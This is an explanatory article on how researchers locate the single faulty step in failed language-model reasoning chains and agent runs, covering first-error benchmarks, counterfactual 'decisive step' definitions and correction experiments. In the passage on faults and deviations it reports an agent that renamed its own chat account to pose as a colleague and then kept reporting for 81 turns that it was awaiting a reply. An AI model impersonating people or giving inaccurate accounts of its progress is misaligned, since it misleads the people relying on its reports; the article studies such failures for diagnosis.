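# Attributing errors in AI reasoning chains to a single faulty step

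## Steps, faults and failures in a reasoning chain

A reasoning chain, or trace, is the sequence of steps a language model writes on the way to an answer. When the answer is wrong, people who evaluate the model often read through the chain and give the number of a single step, such as "step 3", as the place where it went wrong. Sometimes a second model does this instead. A good deal of work in AI now relies on these step numbers.

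*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For each one, the model under test must return the position of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Developers use the same label to train process reward models, which score each step of a chain, unlike outcome reward models, which score only the result. According to *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), the usual training data include a failed solution only as far as its first wrong step. Developers who debug agents (models that act through tools over many steps) want to know what to repair. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents a tool that looks for the first step from which a run does not recover, because the root cause (a term from accident investigation) is hard to find by reading through long runs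 with several agents.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and all the text so far, and the system usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and the process repeats. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write a chain as a question q followed by steps s₁ to s_T, and call the question plus the first t steps a prefix. In that notation the probability of a whole chain is a product in which every step depends on all the earlier ones:

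P(s₁, …, s_T | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(s_T | q, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

Step 2, whether true or false, is part of the input to step 3. Because the model samples its output at random, the same prefix can continue in many ways. A rollout is one completion of a chain that a model generates from a given step onward. A researcher can estimate the chance of success from some point in a chain by cutting the chain there, generating a batch of rollouts and counting how many reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues generated eight from each step when they compared this way of labelling steps with their own. They also point out that models that write long chains often go back over their work, so a step after a mistake may build on the mistake or correct it.

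An agent's run extends the chain beyond the model's own text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes four kinds of information in each step: the internal reasoning, the response or proposed action, the concrete action (such as a file edit or a tool call) and the observation from the environment. Every later step depends on the observation too, although the model did not write it and it may be incomplete or misleading. Several agents can also share one run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which exactly one agent acts at a time, and a step is one agent's turn. Agent runs can be long. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 36 steps for failed runs on a set of retail customer-service tasks, and up to 130 for Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the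 web and handles files.

### An example with two false steps and a missed check

A much shorter chain can raise most of the difficulties. Five people buy tickets together. Each ticket costs 40 euros, the group gets 10% off, and the booking fee is 6 euros per group. The correct total is 186 euros, but the model answers 220.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 40 = 200 | 200 |
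| 2 | The discount is 10, which leaves 190 | The discount is 20, which leaves 180 |
| 3 | The fee is 6 per person, so 190 + 30 = 220 | The fee is 6 for the group, so 180 + 6 = 186 |
| 4 | The work is correct | The work contains two mistakes |
| 5 | The answer is 220 | The answer is 186 |

Steps 2 and 3 are both false. The two mistakes are independent, because the model could have misread the fee without getting the size of the discount wrong, or the reverse. The model missed both mistakes when it checked its work in step 4. The answer is 34 euros too high, 10 from the discount and 24 from the fee.

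Some questions about this chain concern what the model would usually do, so the example needs frequencies. Suppose the model gets step 2 wrong 20% of the time and step 3 wrong 50% of the time, whether or not step 2 was right. When it checks its work, it finds and fixes all errors 25% of the time and otherwise approves the work unchanged. It never changes a correct total to a wrong one. Steps 1 and 5 introduce no errors.

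### What counts as a step

The ticket problem doesn't have to be divided into five steps. A model that put the whole calculation into one paragraph would have produced one faulty step where the table shows two. Step 3 could also be split into three parts: the fee applies to each person; 5 × 6 = 30; 190 + 30 = 220. Only the first part misreads the question, and the rest is correct arithmetic on bad inputs. The coarsest division treats the entire chain as a single step, and *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) observes that an outcome reward model is a process reward model that uses this division.

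*TRACES* (2026) lists four ways researchers divide a reasoning chain into steps: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model inserts as it writes, and by asking a model to divide the text. It finds no consensus in the literature on what a step is. The most common method is to split by paragraph, with a boundary at every blank line. This is convenient but has little other justification. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it as the accepted default but acknowledges that few explicit tests of the choice exist.

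The way a chain is divided makes a large difference to the number of units. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided 100 chains and found an average of 111.7 units per chain by paragraph and 182.3 by sentence. About a quarter of the paragraphs in that sample mixed more than one kind of mental operation, so judging one of them means judging several operations at once. Another method starts a new segment at words that signal a change of direction. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), using a different list of such words raised the average from 22.5 segments per chain to 33.5.

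One way to divide a chain into steps is to ask a capable model to do it, and *ProcessBench* does roughly this. Some solutions had a blank line after every fragment and others ran several moves together, so Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had a model insert new ones, which gave their annotators units of more even size. (The model altered the text in under 0.5% of cases.) But *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model asked twice to divide a long chain may cut it in different places. Written rules help somewhat. *StepWiser* (2025) requires each chunk to serve one purpose and starts a new one where the purpose shifts, while *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps the chain's own numbering wherever it has one. The second rule would preserve the five ticket steps, but it also makes the unit of blame depend on how the model under examination divides its own reasoning.

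The way a model divides its reasoning into steps can change when its reward depends on those steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one training scheme based 40% of a model's reward on the average correctness of its steps. The models learned to split simple operations into many small steps that were easy to get right. This scheme performed worst of those compared.

Dividing the chain into steps differently can also move the fault or remove it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for blocks of text that follow from the preceding text but don't validly support the next block. The fault may lie in the first block, in the second, or in an operation that the first leaves implicit. The method divides both blocks more finely and tests them again. Sometimes the inconsistency disappears, which means the coarse division had created it. *A Survey of Process Reward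 Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in program code, where a reward model can give valid code a lower score only because a step boundary falls at an awkward point in the syntax.

Agents' turns vary widely in size, even though the log records where each begins and ends. For Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, Barke and colleagues took their steps from the troubleshooting guide that the agents follow. A typical run has three steps, each of which expands into about eight substeps, so tracing a failure to step 2 still leaves about eight substeps to search.

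### Fault, deviation and failure

Even if everyone accepts the five ticket steps as they stand, "the mistake" could mean the act of writing 10 instead of 20, the wrong running total that resulted, or the wrong final answer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives engineers separate terms for these. It defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as a deviation in the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Papers on language models mostly use "error" for the faulty step itself, so calling the wrong state a "deviation" avoids confusion.

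In the ticket chain, one fault occurs at step 2. The resulting deviation is the 190 written where 180 should be, which step 3 then uses. The failure occurs only at step 5, when the user receives 220. Step 4, a safeguard against faults, adds no wrong number but does not work.

Separating faults from failures matters because a fault does not always cause a failure. A later step may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it, and Avižienis and colleagues think it is hard to build any system without some accidental redundancy of this sort. The same thing happens in chains of thought. Zheng and colleagues report that expert annotators found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions to olympiad-level problems that reached the correct final answer, and in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems. A single failure can also have several causes. In the engineers' experience, system failures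 often turn out to come from several coexisting faults.

A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of a deviation. Anyone can check the record for the deviation itself, at least in arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what counts as its cause and how far back to look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The paper places the fault in the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. The deviation that did the lasting damage was the belief that Alex had received the question, and the failure was that the agent never fetched the code.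 A reader could reasonably have chosen a different fault, such as the misaddressed message or the absence of any rule to stop an agent from waiting forever.

Deviations also tend to stay hidden for a while, which draws attention to the wrong step. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bad decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automated diagnosis tool for coding agents, often selects the later step where a flawed plan first shows in the code. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs back to their origins, and the median origin lay 18% of the way through the run. In 88 of the runs, they could compare the origin with a step that human annotators had previously marked as decisive, and the origin came first in 37. No human has yet checked the model's records for consistency, so the exact counts may change. The two labels also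 mark different things, so they need not always match.

### Five premises behind blaming one step

The statement "The chain failed because of step 3" contains at least five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

1. Steps can be judged separately. A verdict on one step has to make sense without a verdict on the steps before it. Zheng and colleagues imagine a step that finds x = 2 where the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid and still concern the wrong number, and they see no clear answer to whether those later steps are correct. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of single steps after an error "ill-defined" and label whole prefixes instead. Yang and colleagues do label the later steps, but only with the help of a rule: a step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong, and one that corrects it or takes a sound new approach counts as right.

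2. One step is uniquely picked out. The annotation behind *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) ran into trouble here, since two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. Agent runs are more crowded still. Barke and colleagues found at least two failures along the way in 68% of the Magentic-One runs they studied. Zhang and colleagues allow that a run may contain several mistakes whose correction would each have saved it, and choose the earliest by convention. The convention guarantees a single label, which is a weaker thing than a single culprit.

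3. The failure depended on that step. It is not enough that the step was false, since plenty of false steps do no harm. The claim has to be that the answer would have been right had the step been right. This concerns a chain that nobody wrote, and its truth can vary with what one assumes about the steps that would have followed. Other faults complicate it further: Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault that also reached the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

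4. The written steps produced the answer. A chain is text, and a model might arrive at its answer by some computation that the text does not report. With agents the gap can be cruder. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles its input, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One in a public dataset, Wang, Wen and colleagues discovered that a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset nonetheless names a responsible agent and a decisive step for every one of them.

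5. Correcting that step is the right repair. Some debugging tools act on this premise quite literally: they return the agent to the step they have identified and run it again from there with feedback, as Huo and colleagues describe. Whether that helps depends on what sort of thing went wrong. Someone who rewrites step 2 of the ticket chain has done nothing about a model that gets the discount wrong one time in five. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that a return to the moment just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56 others the trouble lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the restored run would have repeated it. Those are judgements from reading the logs, and nobody has yet re-run the agents to test them.

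## The first false step

In its simplest sense, "the faulty step" means the first false step. This is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before it, whether or not it affected the answer. In the ticket chain, step 1 is true and step 2 is false, because 10% of 200 euros is 20 euros. A reader can therefore identify step 2 as the faulty step without looking at steps 3 to 5.

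### How annotators came to stop at the first error

Annotators were looking for first errors before the term had a clean definition. *AutoPRM* (2024) repeats a rule that Uesato and colleagues used in 2022 to find the first "significant error", meaning a step whose reasoning is incorrect or which puts the correct solution out of reach unless the step is revised. Steps before it count as correct and steps after it as incorrect. A step can meet one of the two conditions for a significant error without meeting the other. A slip in an aside is incorrect but doesn't prevent a correct solution, and a poor choice of method can lead to a dead end without containing a false statement.

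Much later work builds on PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers rated steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition mathematics problems, and the training set contains 800,000 of their labels on 75,000 solutions. They labelled a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The instructions also asked for calculations that a reader can easily verify, so labellers could mark a true step negative if it did too much at once.

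In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several candidate versions of each step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, they read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for stopping there, and neither was about which step made the answer wrong. The first was to make a fair comparison with outcome supervision, in which a reward model is trained only on whether the final result was right. For a failed solution, this is already enough to show that there is a mistake somewhere, so labelling the first mistake adds only its location. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger advantage in information. The second reason was to limit the labellers' work, since anyone who judges a solution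 without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues released *ProcessBench*, a test of finding the earliest error in a solution. They took problems from four public collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and had twelve open models write the solutions. From each collection they chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. An error could be mathematical (a wrong calculation), logical (an invalid deduction), conceptual (a misapplied concept) or one of completeness (a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity). If none of these fitted, the annotators relied on their own expertise.

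Lightman's team had withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers toward one approach. Zheng and colleagues had to provide them, because even doctoral students hesitated over olympiad problems when they were unsure of the right approach. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. When no three agreed, the team discarded the solution, which removed about 30% of the total. They also removed the rare cases (under 1%) where the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error. Every failure left in the benchmark therefore has a first false step that three experts could agree on, which may not be true of failures in general.

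Which step is labelled as the first error also depends on whether an unjustified step counts as one. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a proof with a line in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and marks the first step that lacks justification. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects validity, so a judge that follows the *LeanPRM* convention should sometimes flag a true step before the reference step, the one *ProcessBench* marks as the first error. The *LeanPRM* team suspect that this explains most of their verifier's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, though they haven't tested the idea directly. At three successive points in one training run, the number of flags placed before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The proof checker can also reject a step whose mathematics is sound. In one of the team's examples, a step fails because its Lean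 line names a library result in a form that the installed version does not accept.

### Where *ProcessBench* scores stand

A judge's score on *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly identifies the first false step and *b* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores zero. When the benchmark was released, the best process reward model scored 56.5, GPT-4o 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9.

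Reward models seem to have improved slowly on this test over the next two years. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, reported 75.8 for their own reward model, 1.5 points above the best earlier reward model they list. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had already recorded 78.3 for the largest Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and in September 2026 *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest in its comparison. The top entry in the *GPRM* table is still o1-mini's 87.9, but the table includes none of the frontier models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

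A high score mostly shows that a judge can find errors made by open models from 2024. Pandit and colleagues gave judges the same task on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The reward model that had scored 78.3 fell to 37.3, and the best judge, GPT-5, scored 69.7. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct.

### Why a flawed proof has exactly one first error

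Jia and colleagues give the notion a precise form by labelling prefixes instead of steps. Let y_t be 1 if the question plus the first t steps contain a logical error, and 0 if they don't. Adding more text cannot remove an error from the text already there, so

y_(t+1) ≥ y_t

and the label of the whole chain is the largest of its prefix labels. The labels of any chain are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and either run may be empty. The ticket chain gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If there is a switch from 0 to 1, there is only one, and the step where it happens is the first false step. The definition makes it unique, and nobody has to ask what the model would have written otherwise.

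Looking for the first false step suits a proof very well. Whoever offers a proof claims that every line follows from the lines before it. A single line that doesn't follow makes that claim false, even if the theorem is true and every other line is sound, so checking a proof means looking for the first such line.

There is also a logical reason to stop at the first error. Before it, all the steps are true, so any step that follows from them is true as well. After it, a step can follow from the earlier steps and still be false. Suppose the model had read the booking fee correctly in step 3 and written "190 + 6 = 196". That follows from step 2, but it is false, since the correct total is 186. An annotator could defend labeling the step either correct or incorrect. So the premise that steps can be judged separately holds only up to and including the first error, because every step before that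 has already passed.

A false step in a proof is itself the failure, but when a chain is graded by its final answer, we need an argument to show that a false step caused a wrong answer. Jia and colleagues, who use the principle to train a reward model from final answers alone, write that the first flagged prefix identifies "the earliest step that caused the failure", but their definition does not support that causal claim.

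*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that an answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. In the ordinary sense of "correct", the second assumption is false of real chains, since the *ProcessBench* annotators found faulty steps in many solutions that reached correct answers. The paper avoids this conflict by counting a step as correct whenever at least one correct solution contains it. A false step therefore counts as correct if some solution containing it still reaches the right answer, so "correct" no longer means "true and justified".

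### Steps that inherit, ignore or repair a mistake

Anyone who labels steps after the first error needs a rule for judging them. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers the runs of tool-using agents, *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers reasoning about sound recordings, and *BioPRM* (2026) covers laboratory protocols. Their rules differ from each other and from those used in mathematics.

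| Source | Treatment of steps after the first false one |
|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, second phase | No label |
| Zheng and colleagues | No label |
| Pandit and colleagues | Wrong if the step contains a mistake or derives from one |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong if the step builds on the mistake, right if it corrects it or takes a sound new approach |
| Fan and colleagues | Wrong while the steps depend on the mistake, until the agent corrects it or starts an independent subtask |
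| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong if the step uses the mistake as a premise to go further, right if it only restates it |
| *BioPRM* | Not wrong merely because an earlier step was |

The choice of rule affects what people conclude about failure. In failed runs, Fan and colleagues count 64.6% of steps as incorrect on one set of search questions and 31.9% on a set of tool-use tasks. They infer that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single bad action. Their rule weakens that inference, because under it a run with one early mistake on which everything later depends would also consist almost entirely of incorrect steps.

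Some later mistakes are independent of the first, such as the misread fee in step 3 of the ticket chain. A labeller who follows the second-phase rule of PRM800K stops before step 3, although the fee accounts for 24 of the 34 euros. A strict labeller marks step 3 as wrong, but the mark doesn't show whether the step contains its own mistake or only uses a wrong number from an earlier step.

Repairs, where a model corrects its own earlier mistakes, are even harder for the prefix definition. Yang and colleagues call the first half of their rule error propagation and the second half error cessation. To test whether existing reward models could handle repairs, they assembled two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was correct and one in which the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The figures are the shares of solutions that each reward model recognised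 as correct.

| Reward model | Solutions without errors | Solutions with repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues treat the second column as evidence that reward models handle self-correction badly. That reading is reasonable if the aim is to pick out good solutions. Under the prefix definition, however, a repaired solution still contains an error, so a reward model is right to reject it. Part of the drop may therefore reflect two different meanings of "correct". The same caution applies to the reward model they trained with the new rules. It reaches an F1 score of 0.828 on individual steps, against 0.768 for the best alternative, but it has the advantage of having learned to distinguish building on an error from repairing it.

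If a later step can repair an error, the labels can run 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the inequality above fails. Jia and colleagues confine their main argument to chains without self-correction, and say that a simple transformation extends the method to the rest. A chain might go wrong at step 2, recover at step 4, go wrong again at step 6 and end in failure. The first false step is step 2, but a developer looking for the mistake still present in the answer wants step 6. Defining the target as "the first false step that no later step repairs" would pick out step 6. But to apply that definition, an annotator has to read to the end and decide what counts as a repair, so the label no longer depends on the prefix alone.

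In 25% of the chains where the ticket model gets the discount wrong, it later corrects the error and the user receives the correct total. Step 2 is still the first false step in those chains.

### Wrong turns while exploring

Models that write long reasoning chains try out ideas without quite asserting them. "Suppose n = 1" is neither true nor false, and a proof by contradiction has to begin with a supposition that turns out to be false. In one *LeanPRM* example, the model first considers n = 1, which cannot work. In step 4 it acknowledges this but still tries to establish the required bound. *LeanPRM* labels steps 4 and 5 as errors. The fault begins when the model treats n = 1 as good enough, rather than when it first supposes it.

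A judge that reads only up to the current step can easily miss this distinction. In one analysis by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, such a judge located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When the judge could also see the later steps, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. The researchers attributed this largely to detours, in which a step that looks flawed on its own may be a turning point that later reasoning builds on and confirms.

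That result is awkward for a definition under which later text cannot change a prefix's label. A defender could reply that the later steps only help the judge work out whether the earlier one claimed that n = 1 or just tried it. This is a good reply for ambiguous wording, but it doesn't cover everything in *GPRM*. The judge there also considers whether later steps make reasonable use of the current step and whether that step still serves the original problem, and a true step could fail either test.

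The word "false" fits agents' steps even less well, because a search or a click has no truth value. Fan and colleagues instead label each step effective, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps are reasonable attempts that achieve little, such as opening a valid address and getting an error page. Annotators don't penalise these, because agents often have to learn by trial and error how their surroundings work. For an agent, "first false step" therefore usually means the first harmful one, and identifying it requires judging progress towards the goal. The twenty language models that Fan and colleagues tested had difficulty distinguishing harmful steps from neutral ones.

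### Solutions with several labelled errors

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to one error per solution. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors of specified kinds, which produced 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are erroneous, and the first error comes at about step 8. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

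A judge facing these cases has to assess every step instead of stopping at the first fault, which is a real gain over *ProcessBench*. But the average of 2.1 doesn't measure how many mistakes models make on their own, because GPT-4o inserted these on request. Pandit and colleagues raise the related worry that injected errors may not resemble natural ones. The categories also cover more than false statements. Two of the nine are redundancy and circular reasoning, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, so a redundant step labelled as the first error may be true and justified.

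Labelling every error would at least record both ticket mistakes. The annotator would also have to decide how to treat the false statements in step 4, where the model declares its faulty work correct, and step 5, where it reports 220. Whether these count as further errors or as consequences of earlier ones depends on which row of the rules table the annotator follows.

### From a false step to a cause

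The first false step in a chain can be harmless. Zhao and colleagues try to exclude such cases. They instructed the models that produced the initial labels to count a step as wrong only if it makes an incorrect claim and either a later step relies on that claim or the final answer contains it. They call this the *ProcessBench* convention, but the definition published by Zheng and colleagues considers a step's effects only when the fault is a missing justification, so a miscalculation counts even if nothing depends on it. The stricter rule also loses the main advantage of using the first false step, because the annotator has to trace what each later step used.

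Even then, the rule doesn't establish that the step caused the failure. Step 2 of the ticket chain satisfies the rule because its discount is wrong, step 3 uses the resulting 190, and the error carries through to the answer of 220. But if the model had got the discount right and still misread the fee, it would have added 30 to 180 and answered 210, which is also wrong.

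## The decisive step, whose correction would have saved the answer

Someone who wants to know why a chain failed may prefer to look for a decisive step, one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Unlike the first false step, a decisive step is by definition linked to the outcome, but a reader can't fully determine which step is decisive from the existing chain alone.

### The Who&When definition

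Most research on decisive steps follows *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the 2025 paper in which Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a dataset of failed agent runs. They write τ for a run and set Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, they imagine a corrected run, τ^(i,t). The steps before t stay the same, a correct action replaces the mistaken one, and the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". The mistake is decisive if the corrected run succeeds:

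Δ_(i,t)(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ_(i,t)(τ) = 0

When several mistakes pass this test, Zhang and colleagues name the earliest as the principal cause:

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ_(i,t)(τ) = 1}

(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

They give no reason for choosing the earliest, and they told annotators to apply a different test by looking for the agent with the most serious mistake.

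Later papers have mostly kept the convention. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks for the faulty step by comparing a failed solution with a successful one from the same model. It defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct result, and treats any later steps that could also be repaired as consequences of that one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also takes the earliest decisive error, but only to follow the benchmark's protocol. *ReCast* (2026) calls the resulting label "unique by definition" and adds that the other steps may still contain errors.

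Choosing the earliest decisive step gives a unique label because a set of step numbers has only one minimum. The set also has only one maximum, so choosing the latest decisive step would give a unique label too. Choosing the earliest therefore needs a separate argument, and Zhu and colleagues give part of one.

### What happens after the corrected step

To apply the definition, we need a continuation rule, which is an assumption about what follows the corrected step. The later steps could stay as they were or be ideal, or the model could regenerate them. These rules give different verdicts in the ticket chain.

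Suppose the later steps stay as they were. If this means keeping their exact words, correcting step 2 changes nothing, because step 3 still reads "190 + 30 = 220". A more useful version keeps each move but updates the numbers. With step 2 corrected, the model adds 30 to 180, gets 210 and approves it. With step 3 corrected, it adds 6 to 190 and gets 196. Both totals are wrong, so neither step is decisive. Each mistake is enough to spoil the answer without the other, a situation known as overdetermination. But a working check at step 4 would have caught both mistakes and passed 186 on to step 5, so the only decisive step is the check. (Step 5 just reports the total it receives.)

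If the later steps are ideal, correcting step 2 leads to 186, because an ideal step 3 reads the fee correctly. Correcting step 3 also leads to 186, because an ideal check finds the wrong discount. Correcting step 4 still leads to 186. All three steps are now decisive, and the convention chooses step 2.

The result is the first mistake because ideal later steps repair everything that can still be repaired. Any mistake, even a harmless one, therefore passes the test as long as success remains possible from that point. For example, the model might have miscounted the tickets in step 1, corrected the number immediately, and then made the same two mistakes. Replacing the miscount with the right number and making every later step ideal would give 186. The miscount would then be the earliest decisive step, although it had no effect on the model's answer.

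Zhang and colleagues' phrase "to ensure correctness" seems to describe ideal later steps. But a reader could put more weight on "accordingly" and take it to mean only that the later steps should follow from the corrected one. That reading would be close to keeping the moves and updating the numbers, and it would change the verdict in the ticket chain from step 2 to step 4.

When the model regenerates the later steps, the outcome depends on chance. With step 2 corrected, the model reads the fee correctly half the time. In the other half, the check fixes the answer 25% of the time, so the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. With step 3 corrected, the wrong discount remains and only the check can fix it, so the probability is 0.25. With step 4 corrected, success is certain.

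| Corrected step | Later steps kept | Later steps ideal | Later steps generated again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the discount | 210, wrong | 186, right | Right with probability 0.625 |
| 3, the fee | 196, wrong | 186, right | Right with probability 0.25 |
| 4, the check | 186, right | 186, right | Right with probability 1 |

The Who&When formula treats a corrected run as either a success or a failure, so using it with probabilities requires a threshold. If success must be certain, only step 4 is decisive. If success must be more likely than not, steps 2 and 4 both qualify, and the verdict under the convention is step 2. If one successful rollout is enough, the verdict depends on luck and on how many rollouts the researcher runs.

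The formula in Zhu and colleagues is of this last kind. It keeps the steps before the replacement, regenerates the later ones, and tests whether some replacement leads to a correct answer. It does not require the original step to be wrong. If step 1 of the ticket chain, which is true, is replaced with the same calculation in other words, the model gets both remaining calculations right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The check corrects the answer in a quarter of the other cases, which raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A single rollout would therefore label a true step the root cause more often than not.

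In practice, their method avoids most of this trouble by testing only steps where the failed solution departs from the successful one. But it searches backward from the final answer and stops at the first repair that works, so the step it returns may not be the earliest one, even though the definition requires that. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap in the definition by asking for the earliest *erroneous* step whose correction would bring success.

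Many methods never produce a continuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers define causes by what would have happened after a change, but often have a model predict this from the log. Liao and colleagues' definition lets the corrected run "unfold accordingly", but a model judges whether it would have succeeded. Deng and colleagues ask a model whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step and whether success would have followed from the corrected state. A model that judges the outcome without running the continuation doesn't have to apply a consistent rule about later steps. It might assume ideal later steps for one candidate and a repeated mistake for another, and nobody could tell from its verdict.

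### How much a correction may contain

The definition also depends on what may replace the original step. Suppose someone replaces step 1 of the ticket chain with "5 × 40 = 200. The discount will be 20, and the fee is 6 for the whole group." A model that used these figures would reach 186. Step 1 would then count as decisive under any definition that allows true steps as replacements, even though the original step was correct and the new one only prevents later mistakes.

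Zhu and colleagues require a replacement step to have the same granularity as the original. They don't explain why, but the requirement rules out replacing a one-line calculation with a full solution. It works less well when the original step is broad. Agents often begin by writing a plan, and a corrected plan of the same size can contain guidance for everything that follows. How much the requirement excludes therefore depends on how the run was divided into steps.

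In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a model can diagnose another agent's failure in a simulated back office, where agents issue refunds, correct stock records and write to customers. The diagnosing model reads the failed run, names one step and supplies one replacement action. The software then restores the simulated business to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. To stop the diagnosing model from passing advice to the agent, Canale and Soulis discard free text such as the reason for a refund and shorten most other text.

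Even so, a replacement can supply information. In 419 of the diagnoses, the new action made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy document or an order. These corrections raised the agent's success rate by 41.1 percentage points on average, compared with 46.5 points for the 373 that redid the faulty action directly. The failures differed between the two groups, so the gap is weak evidence about which approach is better. But an effective correction need not replace a mistaken action. In the first group, the agent's fault was an omission, and the correction had to replace whatever the agent was doing at the time.

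### Experiments that make the correction

*TrajAudit* reports the most encouraging test of human labels. Its dataset contains 102 failed runs by coding agents, each with the earliest decisive step marked. For 30 runs chosen at random, the annotators wrote a replacement for the labelled step without looking at the known solution to the task, for example by correcting a mistaken diagnosis or a faulty edit. They kept all the earlier steps and let the agent continue under the same settings. All 30 runs then succeeded.

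This is a strong result, because if corrections at the labelled steps worked only 90% of the time, a sample of 30 would contain no failures only about one time in 25. The paper concludes that the experiment supports the view that each labelled step lies on a causal path to the failure, but that it does not prove the step is the only cause.

The experiment also did not test whether an earlier correction would have worked, so it does not confirm that the labelled steps were the earliest decisive ones. Some of the replacements were plans or diagnoses, which can prevent later mistakes. The selection of runs favoured failures with a single cause. After removing unclear tasks and unfair tests, the team had 364 runs and kept only the 102 in which exactly one test had failed, because several failing tests might reflect separate mistakes and make a single earliest step hard to identify. Some of the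 262 excluded runs may still have had one cause, but we can infer little about them from a perfect rescue rate among the rest.

The experiment also reports no control. An agent that resumes halfway through a run makes its later choices afresh, so it might succeed without any correction. Canale and Soulis measure this with a "paired placebo", in which they restore the run to the same point, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue. They run the placebo and the correction five times each and take the difference between the two success rates.

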